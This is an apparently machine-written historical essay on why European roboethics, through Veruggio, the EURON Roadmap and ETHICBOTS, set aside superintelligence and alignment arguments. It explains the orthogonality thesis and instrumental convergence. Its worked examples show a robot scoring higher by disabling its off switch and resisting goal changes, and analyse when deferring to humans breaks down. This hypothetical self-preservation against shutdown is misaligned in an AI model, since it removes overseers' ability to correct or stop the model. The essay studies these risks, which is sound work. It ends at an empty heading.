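# Why European roboethics did not engage with superintelligence and alignment arguments

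## What was European roboethics?

Roboethics is a branch of applied ethics that concerns the people who design, make and use robots. Italian roboticists named it in the early 2000s, and European research funds paid for much of its early work, including a workshop in Genoa in 2006 and a research project led from Naples. People in the field wrote about who is responsible when a robot causes an accident, how household robots affect the privacy of the people who live with them, and whether an armed robot may fire without a human order.

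During the same years, other writers were worrying about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. They argued that such a system might pursue an objective its makers did not intend, and that people might then be unable to correct or stop it. Roboethicists mostly did not address this argument, partly because of who they were, who paid for their meetings and what they took their subject to be.

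### The word and the symposium

Gianmarco Veruggio, who coined the word "roboethics", is an electronic engineer at Italy's National Research Council. He specialised in robots for extreme environments. According to *The Pransky interview*, a 2017 profile in *Industrial Robot*, he founded the council's robotics laboratory in Genoa in 1989 and led Italy's first underwater robotics campaigns in Antarctica. In 2000 he also founded the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), an association that teaches young people and the public about robots. The profile traces the idea of roboethics to this teaching work.

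Veruggio, the founder of roboethics, dates the word to 2002. In *Roboetica*, a set of lecture slides, Veruggio (2015) gives a definition from that year, which describes roboethics as an applied ethics that develops scientific, cultural and technical tools that people of different social groups and beliefs can share. These tools should encourage the development of robotics for the good of society and individuals, and help prevent its misuse against humankind. Veruggio therefore wanted more robotics, and the danger he included in the definition was misuse by people.

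The word became public at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo. Veruggio organised it with Fiorella Operto, his colleague at the Scuola di Robotica. The Scuola's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists two partners: Paolo Dario's robotics laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, and a theological institute in Rome under José María Galván. Galván and Dario had already been working together on what they called "technoethics" since at least 2001, when both spoke at a workshop on humanoid robots in Japan.

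In *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005), Veruggio argued that the matter was urgent because roboticists still had time to consider the ethics of their work before dramatic events forced them to. Nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had done so only under that pressure, and in many countries an alarmed public had demanded that their research be halted or strictly controlled.

Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, sorted the positions that emerged at the two-day meeting. Some participants regarded their work as strictly technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot would respect social conventions or help elderly people. A third group thought about the long term, but Cerqui's example of a long-term question was the digital divide between rich and poor countries. Writers on superintelligence use the phrase differently.

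### Who paid, and for what

In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), part of the European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme, agreed to fund a workshop to draw up a roadmap of ethical issues. The Scuola di Robotica had proposed it with Sant'Anna and a French laboratory, LAAS. Veruggio first planned the workshop for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. It led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a preliminary and admittedly incomplete classification of the ethical problems in robotics, which drew on more than 50 contributors. Release 1.1 (Veruggio, 2006) is dated July 2006.

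According to Veruggio and Operto's *Roboethics* (2006), the organisers chose participants for their earlier involvement in similar meetings, cross-cultural attitude and interest in applied ethics. These criteria favoured people who had already taken part in such discussions. They would not have excluded a theorist of machine intelligence, but they gave the organisers no particular reason to invite one.

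The second large European grant funded ETHICBOTS, a project that ran from 2005 to 2008 and brought together researchers in AI, robotics, anthropology, psychology and moral philosophy. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II, coordinated it. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the project's subject as the integration of human beings with artificial entities, namely software agents, robots that share a space with people, and bionic devices inside the body. The issues listed range from human identity and economic discrimination to the accountability of autonomous systems and responsibility for unintended uses in war. The project covered software agents from the start, so European roboethicists did not look only at machines with bodies.

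The applicants also promised the Commission that they would shift attention "from limitation to encouragement, guidance, and promotion" of responsible research. This matches Veruggio's definition, as one would expect of a field whose founders built robots and whose sponsors financed robotics. It doesn't mean they were complacent, since Veruggio campaigned for years against giving robots what he called a licence to kill.

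Rafael Capurro, a philosopher known for his work on information ethics, was one of the ETHICBOTS researchers and later chronicled the field. In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, he and three co-authors reviewed the rules already in force and found only a few that dealt explicitly with robots, but a vast number that might apply to them (Nagenborg et al., 2008). In *The Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro (2011) wrote that the ethical questions already raised by human-robot interaction were less ambitious in theory than creating moral machines, but more important in practice.

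A later article, *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution* (Siciliano and Tamburrini, 2019), shows how roboethicists worked on a concrete problem. Siciliano and Tamburrini started from general principles, including that human beings must share out responsibility for what robots do, and applied them to one class of machine at a time. For surgical robots they used a scale of six levels, from a device with no autonomy to one that performs a whole operation unsupervised. At the level where a robot corrects the surgeon's hand, they required that the surgeon be able to override the correction. At a higher level, where the robot proposes a strategy, they required that the surgeon understand the proposal well enough to refuse it. They expected this to become harder as robots learn from data that other robots have produced.

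The robotics society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a technical committee on roboethics in 2004. Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, recalled that the committee had been proposed at the Sanremo symposium. Its first members were Dario, the American Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie of Japan, and Veruggio later became one of its co-chairs. According to the committee's page, IEEE-RAS's *Robot ethics*, the discussion began mainly with military robots and later turned towards social ones. All these bodies overlapped. Tamburrini's project was presented at the Genoa workshop, and the chairs of the IEEE committee met there during the sessions.

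### One care robot and three kinds of question

The phrase "robot ethics" covers at least three subjects, and people in the field have often confused them. One example that helps separate them is a robot that looks after an elderly woman who lives alone. It fetches things, reminds her to take her tablets and calls for help if she falls.

People working in roboethics ask about the people around a robot, such as who is liable if it knocks a woman over and who can see what its cameras record. Veruggio and Operto discussed almost exactly this case in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview published in 2010. They began with the right to dignity, which they took to imply that no machine should harm a person. They then listed what could go wrong: the robot's internal evaluations may be unreliable, its behaviour may be unpredictable, or an outsider may take control of it and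 use it for fraud. They therefore wanted designers to make every evaluation and action traceable, and every robot identifiable. They also worried about the woman's state of mind, since a robot may replace visits from other people.

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. Suppose the woman's daughter has told the robot to make sure her mother takes the tablets, and the woman tells it to leave her alone. Someone has to decide what the robot will do and express that decision in a form a computer can execute. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) opens with a similar conflict, asking whether the robot should obey its owner, the more powerful person, or whoever makes the more ethical request. Asaro observed that a human being can choose a moral scheme in the moment, whereas a robot's designers must choose one for it.

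The more ambitious researchers in machine ethics hope for what Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* calls explicit ethical agents. Such a machine would recognise the ethically relevant facts in many different situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Some people think this is impossible because ethics cannot be computed, but Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, as Scientific American pointed out, thought of moral decisions as a kind of arithmetic.

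Questions about moral status concern the robot itself. Would it be wrong to abuse it, or to wipe its memory when the woman dies? Could it be to blame for her fall? Torrance noted in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* that the answers depend on whether one sees robots as tools or as embryonic persons. In his slides, Veruggio reserved moral agency, and any talk of robots' rights, for a hypothetical robot that has a conscience and can choose freely while fully understanding the consequences. Asaro preferred a continuum of moral agency, with children as the familiar example of partly responsible beings. But he warned against crediting robots with moral agency too early, because people could then escape responsibility for what they use robots to do.

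The labels have never had fixed meanings. Veruggio used "robot ethics" for technical safety and security procedures in the 2010 interview, and as another name for machine ethics in his 2015 slides. The IEEE committee uses it for the whole field. There was also a disagreement of substance, because Asaro wanted a single framework for all three subjects while Veruggio ranked them. Veruggio held that robots are tools, that their makers carry the responsibility, and that any code inside a robot must come out of a prior human debate.

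Loss of control has no obvious place in this scheme. Imagine that a distant successor of the care robot were far more intelligent than its makers, and that its objective gave it a reason to prevent anyone from changing its instructions. Liability rules would determine who pays for the damage, which is little help if nobody can stop the machine. A moral code built into the machine might solve the problem or might be its cause. The danger would exist whether or not the machine had feelings or rights. Roboethics came closest to addressing this in a recommendation of the ETHICBOTS project, which Veruggio and Operto repeated in a discussion of military robots. The recommendation was that where humans and robots share control, humans should hold the higher rank, as far as cost-benefit and risk analyses allow. This assumes that the designers can enforce the ranking.

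### How European was it?

The funding and the leading organisers were European, but some members were not. Arkin and Tanie sat on the IEEE committee from the start, and Georgia Tech, Arkin's university, welcomed the Roadmap as evidence of progress. The American roboticist George Bekey also joined the committee. Describing his route to it in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Bekey (2010) said he had accepted large contracts from the US Defense Department in the 1990s and grown steadily more uncomfortable with work on military robots.

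Still, the founders thought there was something European about roboethics. Dario called Europe's humanist culture a solid base for the new engineering. Veruggio contrasted three ways of regulating technology. He thought that Americans rely on scientific data and leave the rest to the courts, that Japan and South Korea proceed pragmatically, with government committees drafting guidelines, and that Europeans write rules for science as part of founding a political community. This is an engineer's rough sketch, and a political scientist would dispute it, but it does show that he expected roboethics to lead to law. He hoped for international law.

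British researchers fit the label "European roboethics" least well, because some of the best known worked on the subjects Veruggio had put second and third. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, discussed an "Asimovian" robot, named after the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws forbid robots to harm people. A philosopher had judged the robot ethical in a limited sense because it takes the consequences of its actions into account. Winfield saw huge potential for good in explicit ethical agents. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, took up moral status in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* and argued that people have a duty not to build AI systems to which they would owe anything. The label is therefore best read as a name for the Italian-led network and its EU-funded projects, rather than for everything Europeans wrote about robots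 and morals.

### Dates, 2002–2018

- **2002:** Veruggio coins the word.
- **2004:** The Sanremo symposium meets in January. The IEEE's robotics society sets up its committee.
- **2005:** EURON funds the Genoa workshop, and ETHICBOTS begins.
- **2006:** The workshop meets, and the Roadmap follows in July. In December the *International Review of Information Ethics* publishes an issue on robotics, with the papers by Veruggio and Operto and by Asaro.
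- **2008:** ETHICBOTS ends. The *Springer Handbook of Robotics* appears with a chapter on roboethics.
- **2009–2011:** A further EU project, ETICA, studies the ethics of emerging information technologies.
- **2013:** Campaigners launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
- **2017:** The European Parliament votes for a study of electronic personhood, a possible legal status for the most autonomous robots. In July Italy's national bioethics committee issues an opinion on the field, *Sviluppi della robotica e della roboetica* (2017).
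- **June 2018:** The European Commission sets up its High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members.

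## What do the superintelligence and alignment arguments say?

The argument that most roboethicists left alone concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. A handful of writers put it together over about fifty years, and they did not agree on every point. Most versions have these steps:

1. People may one day build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It could then design a better one still.
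2. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any objective, including a pointless or harmful one.
3. People who write down an objective for a machine will probably leave out something they care about.
4. Whatever its objective, a machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the same objective and gaining resources.
5. A machine with a faulty objective would therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and a capable enough machine might succeed.

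The claim about self-improvement is the most speculative, and the others do not depend on it. A machine that never redesigned itself could still have a faulty objective and a reason to protect that objective. Self-improvement matters mainly because it might make the machine too powerful for anyone to overrule, and might do so quickly.

### Machines that design machines

The idea of machines designing ever better machines comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

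Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks on artificial intelligence that he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an IEEE meeting in January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

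This argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better the machine would be or how long each round of design would take. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, progress could be slow rather than explosive.

### Intelligence and goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom counted social skills among the abilities in which a superintelligence must far surpass people. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. He warned readers not to assume that a superintelligence would have human motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, with no tendency to rebel, or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. In the second case, it might turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

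Bostrom argued that such an intelligent machine would keep pursuing paperclips, however silly that goal might seem. It would evaluate any change of goal by the goal it already had, and if it stopped pursuing paperclips, it would make fewer of them. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, made the same point about people. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other humans not die.

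In 2003 this reasoning made Bostrom rather hopeful. He argued that a machine that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly, and that it could help people survive other dangers, such as terrorists with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the paperclip example into the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition is narrow enough that philosophers who believe a fully rational being would understand moral truths and act on them can still accept the thesis. A machine might plan superbly while lacking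 whatever faculty moral understanding requires.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a very unintelligent machine that might not be capable of complex motives. He also said that the thesis concerns what is possible, not how easy it would be to build in a given goal. Arguing from the thesis to a real danger requires a reason to think that engineers would give a machine a bad goal.

### Objectives that leave something out

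Engineers with good intentions could cause harm by accident. Yudkowsky distinguished between technical failure, in which their code does not work the way they think it does, and philosophical failure, in which it works as planned but they aimed at the wrong thing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a more mathematical explanation in a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Suppose that an outcome depends on *n* variables and the stated objective includes only *k* of them. A system that maximises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, since this does not reduce the objective and may increase it slightly. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible.

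If the objective of the elderly woman's care robot counts only her falls, it leaves out her freedom to walk around the house. The plan with the highest score would then be to keep her in bed all day, because that would prevent falls. Russell compared such outcomes to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The designers could add freedom of movement to the objective, but they could not be sure that nothing else was missing.

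In today's household appliances, this is an ordinary design fault that someone corrects. The argument becomes alarming only if the machine has a reason to prevent the correction.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied that reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. He summarised the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and later posted a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Ronald Arkin, one of the first members of the IEEE's roboethics committee, had spoken there about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful.

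He used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built the system. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it rates actions that lead to this very low and will avoid them. More computers and energy would allow more or better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and no built-in reason to care whom it harms in doing so. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because they would mean less chess in future.

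Omohundro assumed that the machine's preferences would be consistent enough to express as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. He defended this with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that a machine that inspected its own design would have an incentive to remove such flaws. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them.

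Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though filing them serves most of their goals.

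Giving a machine a limited goal may not limit the resources it seeks. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check and recheck the count, as long as no alternative has a higher expected value. But he also listed situations that complicate the thesis. An agent that lacks technology that makes resources easy to acquire, or that faces rivals of similar power, may find further resources not worth pursuing. Both he and Omohundro described unusual cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance to make a promise or threat more believable.

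### The switch, with numbers

In a 1951 radio lecture, Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. People were still proposing this sixty-five years later, when Russell objected in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that the proposal assumes a superintelligent machine would not think of the possibility of being switched off.

Suppose a robot gains 10 points for finishing a task but has a 40% chance of being switched off first. If it leaves its off switch alone, it finishes 60% of the time and averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point but always finishes, so it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch.

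In general, if the task is worth *V* points and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, disabling the switch raises the expected score whenever doing so loses fewer than *p* × *V* points. In this example, *p* × *V* is 4 points.

The example involves no fear of death, consciousness or emotion, and the robot does not need a body. The numbers would stay the same if the robot were a program that trades shares and the switch were an administrator's password.

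The calculation makes several assumptions. The score depends only on finishing the task, and a robot that is off scores zero. The robot can plan far enough ahead to take the off switch into account, has a way of disabling it that always works, and can estimate the chance that someone will use it. Most machines of the 2000s failed at least one of these conditions. The calculation also treats being switched off as an obstacle, like a power cut, that gives the robot no information about whether the task was a good idea.

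Designers might try changing the scores. A 5-point penalty for tampering would make the robot leave the switch alone, unless it found another way to avoid being switched off that the penalty didn't cover. Alternatively, they could award 10 points for being switched off, the same as for finishing. The robot would then lose nothing by allowing it, but it would score just as well by switching itself off at once and doing no work. Researchers who studied this approach in 2015 ran into the same problem.

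### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, proposed a different remedy. It describes a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a particular human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking, announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

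Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human. If the robot acts without asking, the average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human allows the action only when it is worth +10, the average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5. Waiting is the best of the three options, so the robot now has a reason, under its own objective, to leave the switch alone.

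The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the human's knowledge. If lightning, rather than a person, turned the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half of −5, or −2.5, and the robot would do better to shut itself down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

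This calculation has its own assumptions, some of them demanding. The human must know which case is real and choose accordingly. Asking the human must have no drawbacks. The human's decision must also be the robot's only source of information, because otherwise the robot might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and decide for itself. Most importantly, someone must already have built a robot that aims at what the human wants, which is a large part of the problem the argument started with.

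Human error also affects whether a robot should let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to cover any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. The table below keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and assumes that the human is equally likely to err in good cases and bad ones.

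| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | +5 | 33% |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% |

Above the limit, the robot switches itself off in the top row and goes ahead without asking in the other two. So a robot that is almost certain it knows what people want has little reason to defer to a fallible person, and if it is wrong, the original danger returns. Making the robot very unsure of everything does not solve this, because a robot that doubts its own evaluations does less useful work.

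### What was in print, and when

By the Sanremo symposium in January 2004, Good's paper had been available for almost forty years in a series called *Advances in Computers*, and Bostrom's paperclip example had appeared the year before in the proceedings of a systems-research institute. Neither was an obvious place for a roboticist to look. The general argument about subgoals came later, in papers by Omohundro that Bostrom called pioneering.

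The literature on the catastrophic risks of AI was still thin when the Genoa workshop opened in February 2006. Yudkowsky wrote that, as of January that year, he could find no major works on the subject to cite. This seems to give Bostrom's work slightly too little credit, but Yudkowsky had good reason to look carefully. The draft of his own chapter is dated 31 August 2006, the month after the Roadmap came out. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

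By 2012 the arguments were easier to find. Omohundro's paper had been online since November 2007 and in a conference volume since February 2008. The third edition of Russell's textbook, from 2009, discussed the intelligence explosion and cited Omohundro and Yudkowsky, so computer science students could come across the idea in class. In May 2012 Bostrom's two theses appeared in *Minds and Machines*, an academic journal on the philosophy of AI.

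When the European Parliament voted on electronic personhood in 2017, the argument was in the newspapers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had voiced similar fears in public. The mathematical treatment of the off switch dated only from November 2016.

### Which steps people disputed

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book-length exchange about machine self-improvement. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that a single machine could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world.

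Writers disagreed about whether intelligence brings good aims with it. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make powerful machines safer than Omohundro and Bostrom feared. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The claim about subgoals drew the most direct denials. In 2015 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, held that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. The worked example is a fair answer, because its robot has no such programming, but it applies only to machines that plan in the way the example assumes. How many real systems would do so was an open question. Omohundro expected almost all sufficiently powerful systems to plan this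 way, while Yudkowsky, who was at least as worried, warned readers against generalising about all possible minds. As late as December 2018, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, still dismissed the claim about subgoals.

Lanier, a computer scientist, rejected the fear of superior machines as a religious story imposed on a technical field. He thought it hid the people whose work the machines relied on, such as the translators whose texts trained translation software. His other complaint resembled Russell's, perhaps more closely than he realised. He wrote that a recommendation system that learns from choices it has influenced ends up measuring which manipulations work.

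Others accepted much of the argument but disputed what to do. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) granted that progress in AI presents problems nobody can yet solve. He denied that this was a reason to delay progress, since people can rationally expect to solve some problems they have not yet solved.

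## Did the roboethicists know these arguments?

Some of them did, at least by title. The bibliography of the Roboethics Roadmap (July 2006) includes the 2003 paper in which Bostrom described the paperclip machine, but the text does not discuss that paper. Veruggio and the other contributors explicitly set aside robots with consciousness, free will and emotions. A machine can skilfully pursue the wrong objective without any of these, so Bostrom's argument fell outside both the problems they studied and those they said they were leaving for later.

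In 2006 the founders of roboethics postponed questions about conscious robots, which they thought might matter one day. By 2010 Veruggio was rejecting the idea of a robot rebellion as a legend. That idea was cruder than the argument Bostrom and Omohundro had made, and it is harder to tell whether he knew their argument.

### Ten years and eight kinds of robot

The contributors limited the Roadmap to about a decade because they thought they could reasonably infer developments over that period from the robotics of their day. EURON's general research roadmap, which included the ethics project, covered the next 20 years. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, presented that December at a conference on humanoid robots in Genoa, Veruggio explained that the contributors had tried to analyse "the current situation rather than the imaginable".

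They adopted EURON's classification of robots with a few changes and listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each of eight fields. The table gives one problem and one recommendation per field.

| Field | Examples | A problem | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Museum guides, babysitters | Unpredictable behaviour | Let operators limit the robot's autonomy |
| Advanced production systems | Welding and painting arms | Lost jobs | Teach workers new skills |
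| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Cleaners, networked houses | Unclear liability for misbehaviour | Update safety and security standards |
| Network robotics | Robot teams working over the internet | Essential services that depend on complex systems | Update fault-tolerance standards |
| Outdoor robotics | Mining trucks, underwater vehicles | Overexploitation of the planet | Study the effects on nature |
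| Health care and quality of life | Surgical robots, artificial limbs | Potentially fatal breakdowns | Form joint committees with bioethicists |
| Military robotics | Autonomous tanks, exoskeletons | Confusion in complex, hostile settings | Promote public debate |
| Education and entertainment | Robot kits, robot toys | Children who confuse the real and the imaginary | Have psychologists monitor the effects |

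A safety engineer or a trade union official would recognise most of these problems. The contributors' boldest forecast was that all robots would be online and that, once the web was as fast as a robot's internal wiring, the machine would "explode" into specialised systems spread across the net. They foresaw that teams of such robots might behave unpredictably and that hackers might attack them. Their only recommendation for the whole field was the one about fault-tolerance standards.

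They also adopted the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against a threatened harm even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. They derived rules on informed consent, discrimination and data protection from it, and added Tamburrini's remark that precaution should not paralyse science. They did not use it to discuss unlikely but very large harms, although one might expect the principle to lead to such a discussion.

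### Human ethics before artificial ethics

The Roadmap says it is about the human ethics of robots' designers, manufacturers and users, not the robot's own "artificial ethics". Veruggio and the contributors presented this as a choice. They said they were "informed about" papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions, and about the possibility that robots would one day be moral entities equal or even superior to human beings. But they found other problems more urgent, including military robots, terrorism and devices implanted in the human body.

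The contributors also argued that unless roboethics first took root in society, there would be no basis for putting an artificial ethics into a robot's control system. This is fairly plausible, since engineers who write moral rules into a machine have to get them from somewhere. It also leaves room for machine ethics later. The contributors described the Roadmap as an open work and this choice as one they had made for the first release.

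In the passage on scope, the word "premature" applies to the possible emergence in robots of "human functions" such as consciousness, free will, self-consciousness, a sense of dignity and emotions. The contributors said they had therefore skipped the debates over whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves and whether robots deserve the respect and rights that human workers have. Both debates concern what people owe to robots, and the list includes nothing about what a very capable robot might do to people.

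That question did not fit under "long-term concerns" either. The contributors used the phrase as Cerqui had, with the digital divide as their example. Researchers with such concerns wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poorer ones. Their time horizon may have been long, but the inequality they worried about already existed.

### Which scenarios counted as science fiction

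In the chapter on humanoids, Veruggio and the contributors wrote that one of robotics' most ambitious aims is to build a machine that can act on its own in unfamiliar, changing surroundings and is as intelligent and capable as a person, or more so. This aim comes close to the first step of the argument about superintelligence, but they did not ask what would happen if somebody achieved it. The closest they came was listing a "feeling of subordination towards robots" among psychological problems, alongside panic and troubled attachments.

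The roboethicists took learning machines seriously. They described robots that start with models of the world loaded by their designers, then develop by trial and error, observing and evaluating the effects of their actions. Such a robot acquires some autonomy and may behave in ways its designers cannot predict. They listed unpredictable behaviour as a problem for humanoids, household robots, robot teams and military robots.

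They wrote that people need not imagine "Sci-Fi scenarios" in which robots have consciousness, free will and emotions, because within a few years everyone would be living with robots that have self-knowledge and autonomy in the engineering sense of those words. This distinction matters most for the present question. It was a sensible answer to readers whose ideas about robots came from films, and it meant that people could worry about how a robot behaves without first settling whether it can feel.

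But it sorted the possibilities into only two groups, conscious robots in fiction and unpredictable robots in the near future. The robot in the earlier example that disables its off switch fits neither group, because it has no feelings or free will, and anyone who knows its scores can easily predict its behaviour.

Unpredictability and a faulty objective are different problems. Suppose the care robot has learned from experience and surprises its designers by handing the woman the wrong box of tablets. More testing might have revealed the fault. If it keeps her in bed all day because its objective counts only falls, it is doing what the designers specified, and more training would make it better at doing so. The Roadmap's recommendations fit the first case much better than the second. They include a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers, and hardware and software keys against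 misuse.

One recommendation does address control directly, proposing that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Russell or Omohundro would have agreed, but would have doubted that the limit would hold, since a robot that plans far enough ahead may treat it as an obstacle. The contributors wrote as though a limit would work once engineers had installed it, which was reasonable for the robots of 2006.

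They even knew of an idea that could have supported a different approach. Their summary of views on robots included that of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, who held that an artificial agent can do good or evil without mental states or free will. He called this "mind-less morality". If a machine can do evil without a mind, consciousness is a poor test of which scenarios are worth discussing. But the contributors reported Floridi's view as a position on moral agency and did not apply it to danger.

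The Roadmap also summarises the view of J. Storrs Hall, an American writer on machine ethics who expected people to create machines that exceed them both intellectually and morally. This optimistic view is the only developed position in the Roadmap on robots more intelligent than people. It assumes that virtue will grow with intelligence, which Bostrom told his readers not to assume.

### What the bibliography proves

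The bibliography is the best evidence that the roboethicists were not simply ignorant of these arguments. Several of its roughly eighty entries concern machines that surpass people. It includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* (1999) and a paper by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, on when computer hardware will match the human brain. It also lists *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make human beings an endangered species, and proposed giving up some lines of research.

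Two entries come closer still to the alignment argument. One is Bostrom's 2003 paper, with a link to the copy on his website. The other is *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener compared learning machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants people exactly what they ask for even when they meant something else. He was describing the problem of the faulty objective forty years before the Sanremo symposium, in a book that roboticists could be expected to respect.

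The Roadmap's bibliography may not show much about what people had read. It looks like the work of several people whose suggestions nobody fully checked. Four works appear twice, including Joy's essay, and an article on Asimov's laws by Roger Clarke, an Australian computer scientist, is listed under the initials of the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. The entries are not tied to particular passages, and Bostrom's name appears only in the bibliography. This is enough to conclude that at least one contributor had come across his paper and thought it relevant, but not that Veruggio had read it or that the workshop in Genoa had debated it.

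The contributors may have known Bostrom mainly as a writer about human enhancement. Their bibliography includes a second paper of his, on the dignity of "posthuman" beings, meaning people whom technology has greatly enhanced. They also listed the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had helped to found in 1998, among organisations that readers might consult, and described it as a group that wants people to be "better than well". Enhancement was one of their urgent subjects because of robotic limbs and brain implants. This is a guess about how they saw him, but it would explain why his paper on superintelligence is in the bibliography and its argument is absent from the text.

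The programme for the Sanremo symposium in January 2004 included a session called "Robots beyond Humans". The title shows that the organisers were open to the subject, but not that anyone there discussed loss of control.

Later editors noticed that the two literatures belonged together. The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* reprints Bostrom's 2003 paper and Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article one after the other, though in separate parts of the book. In that article, Veruggio and Operto repeated almost word for word the Roadmap's ten-year scope and its judgement that human functions in robots were premature, but they dropped most of the Roadmap's bibliography.

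### From "possible" to "purely hypothetic"

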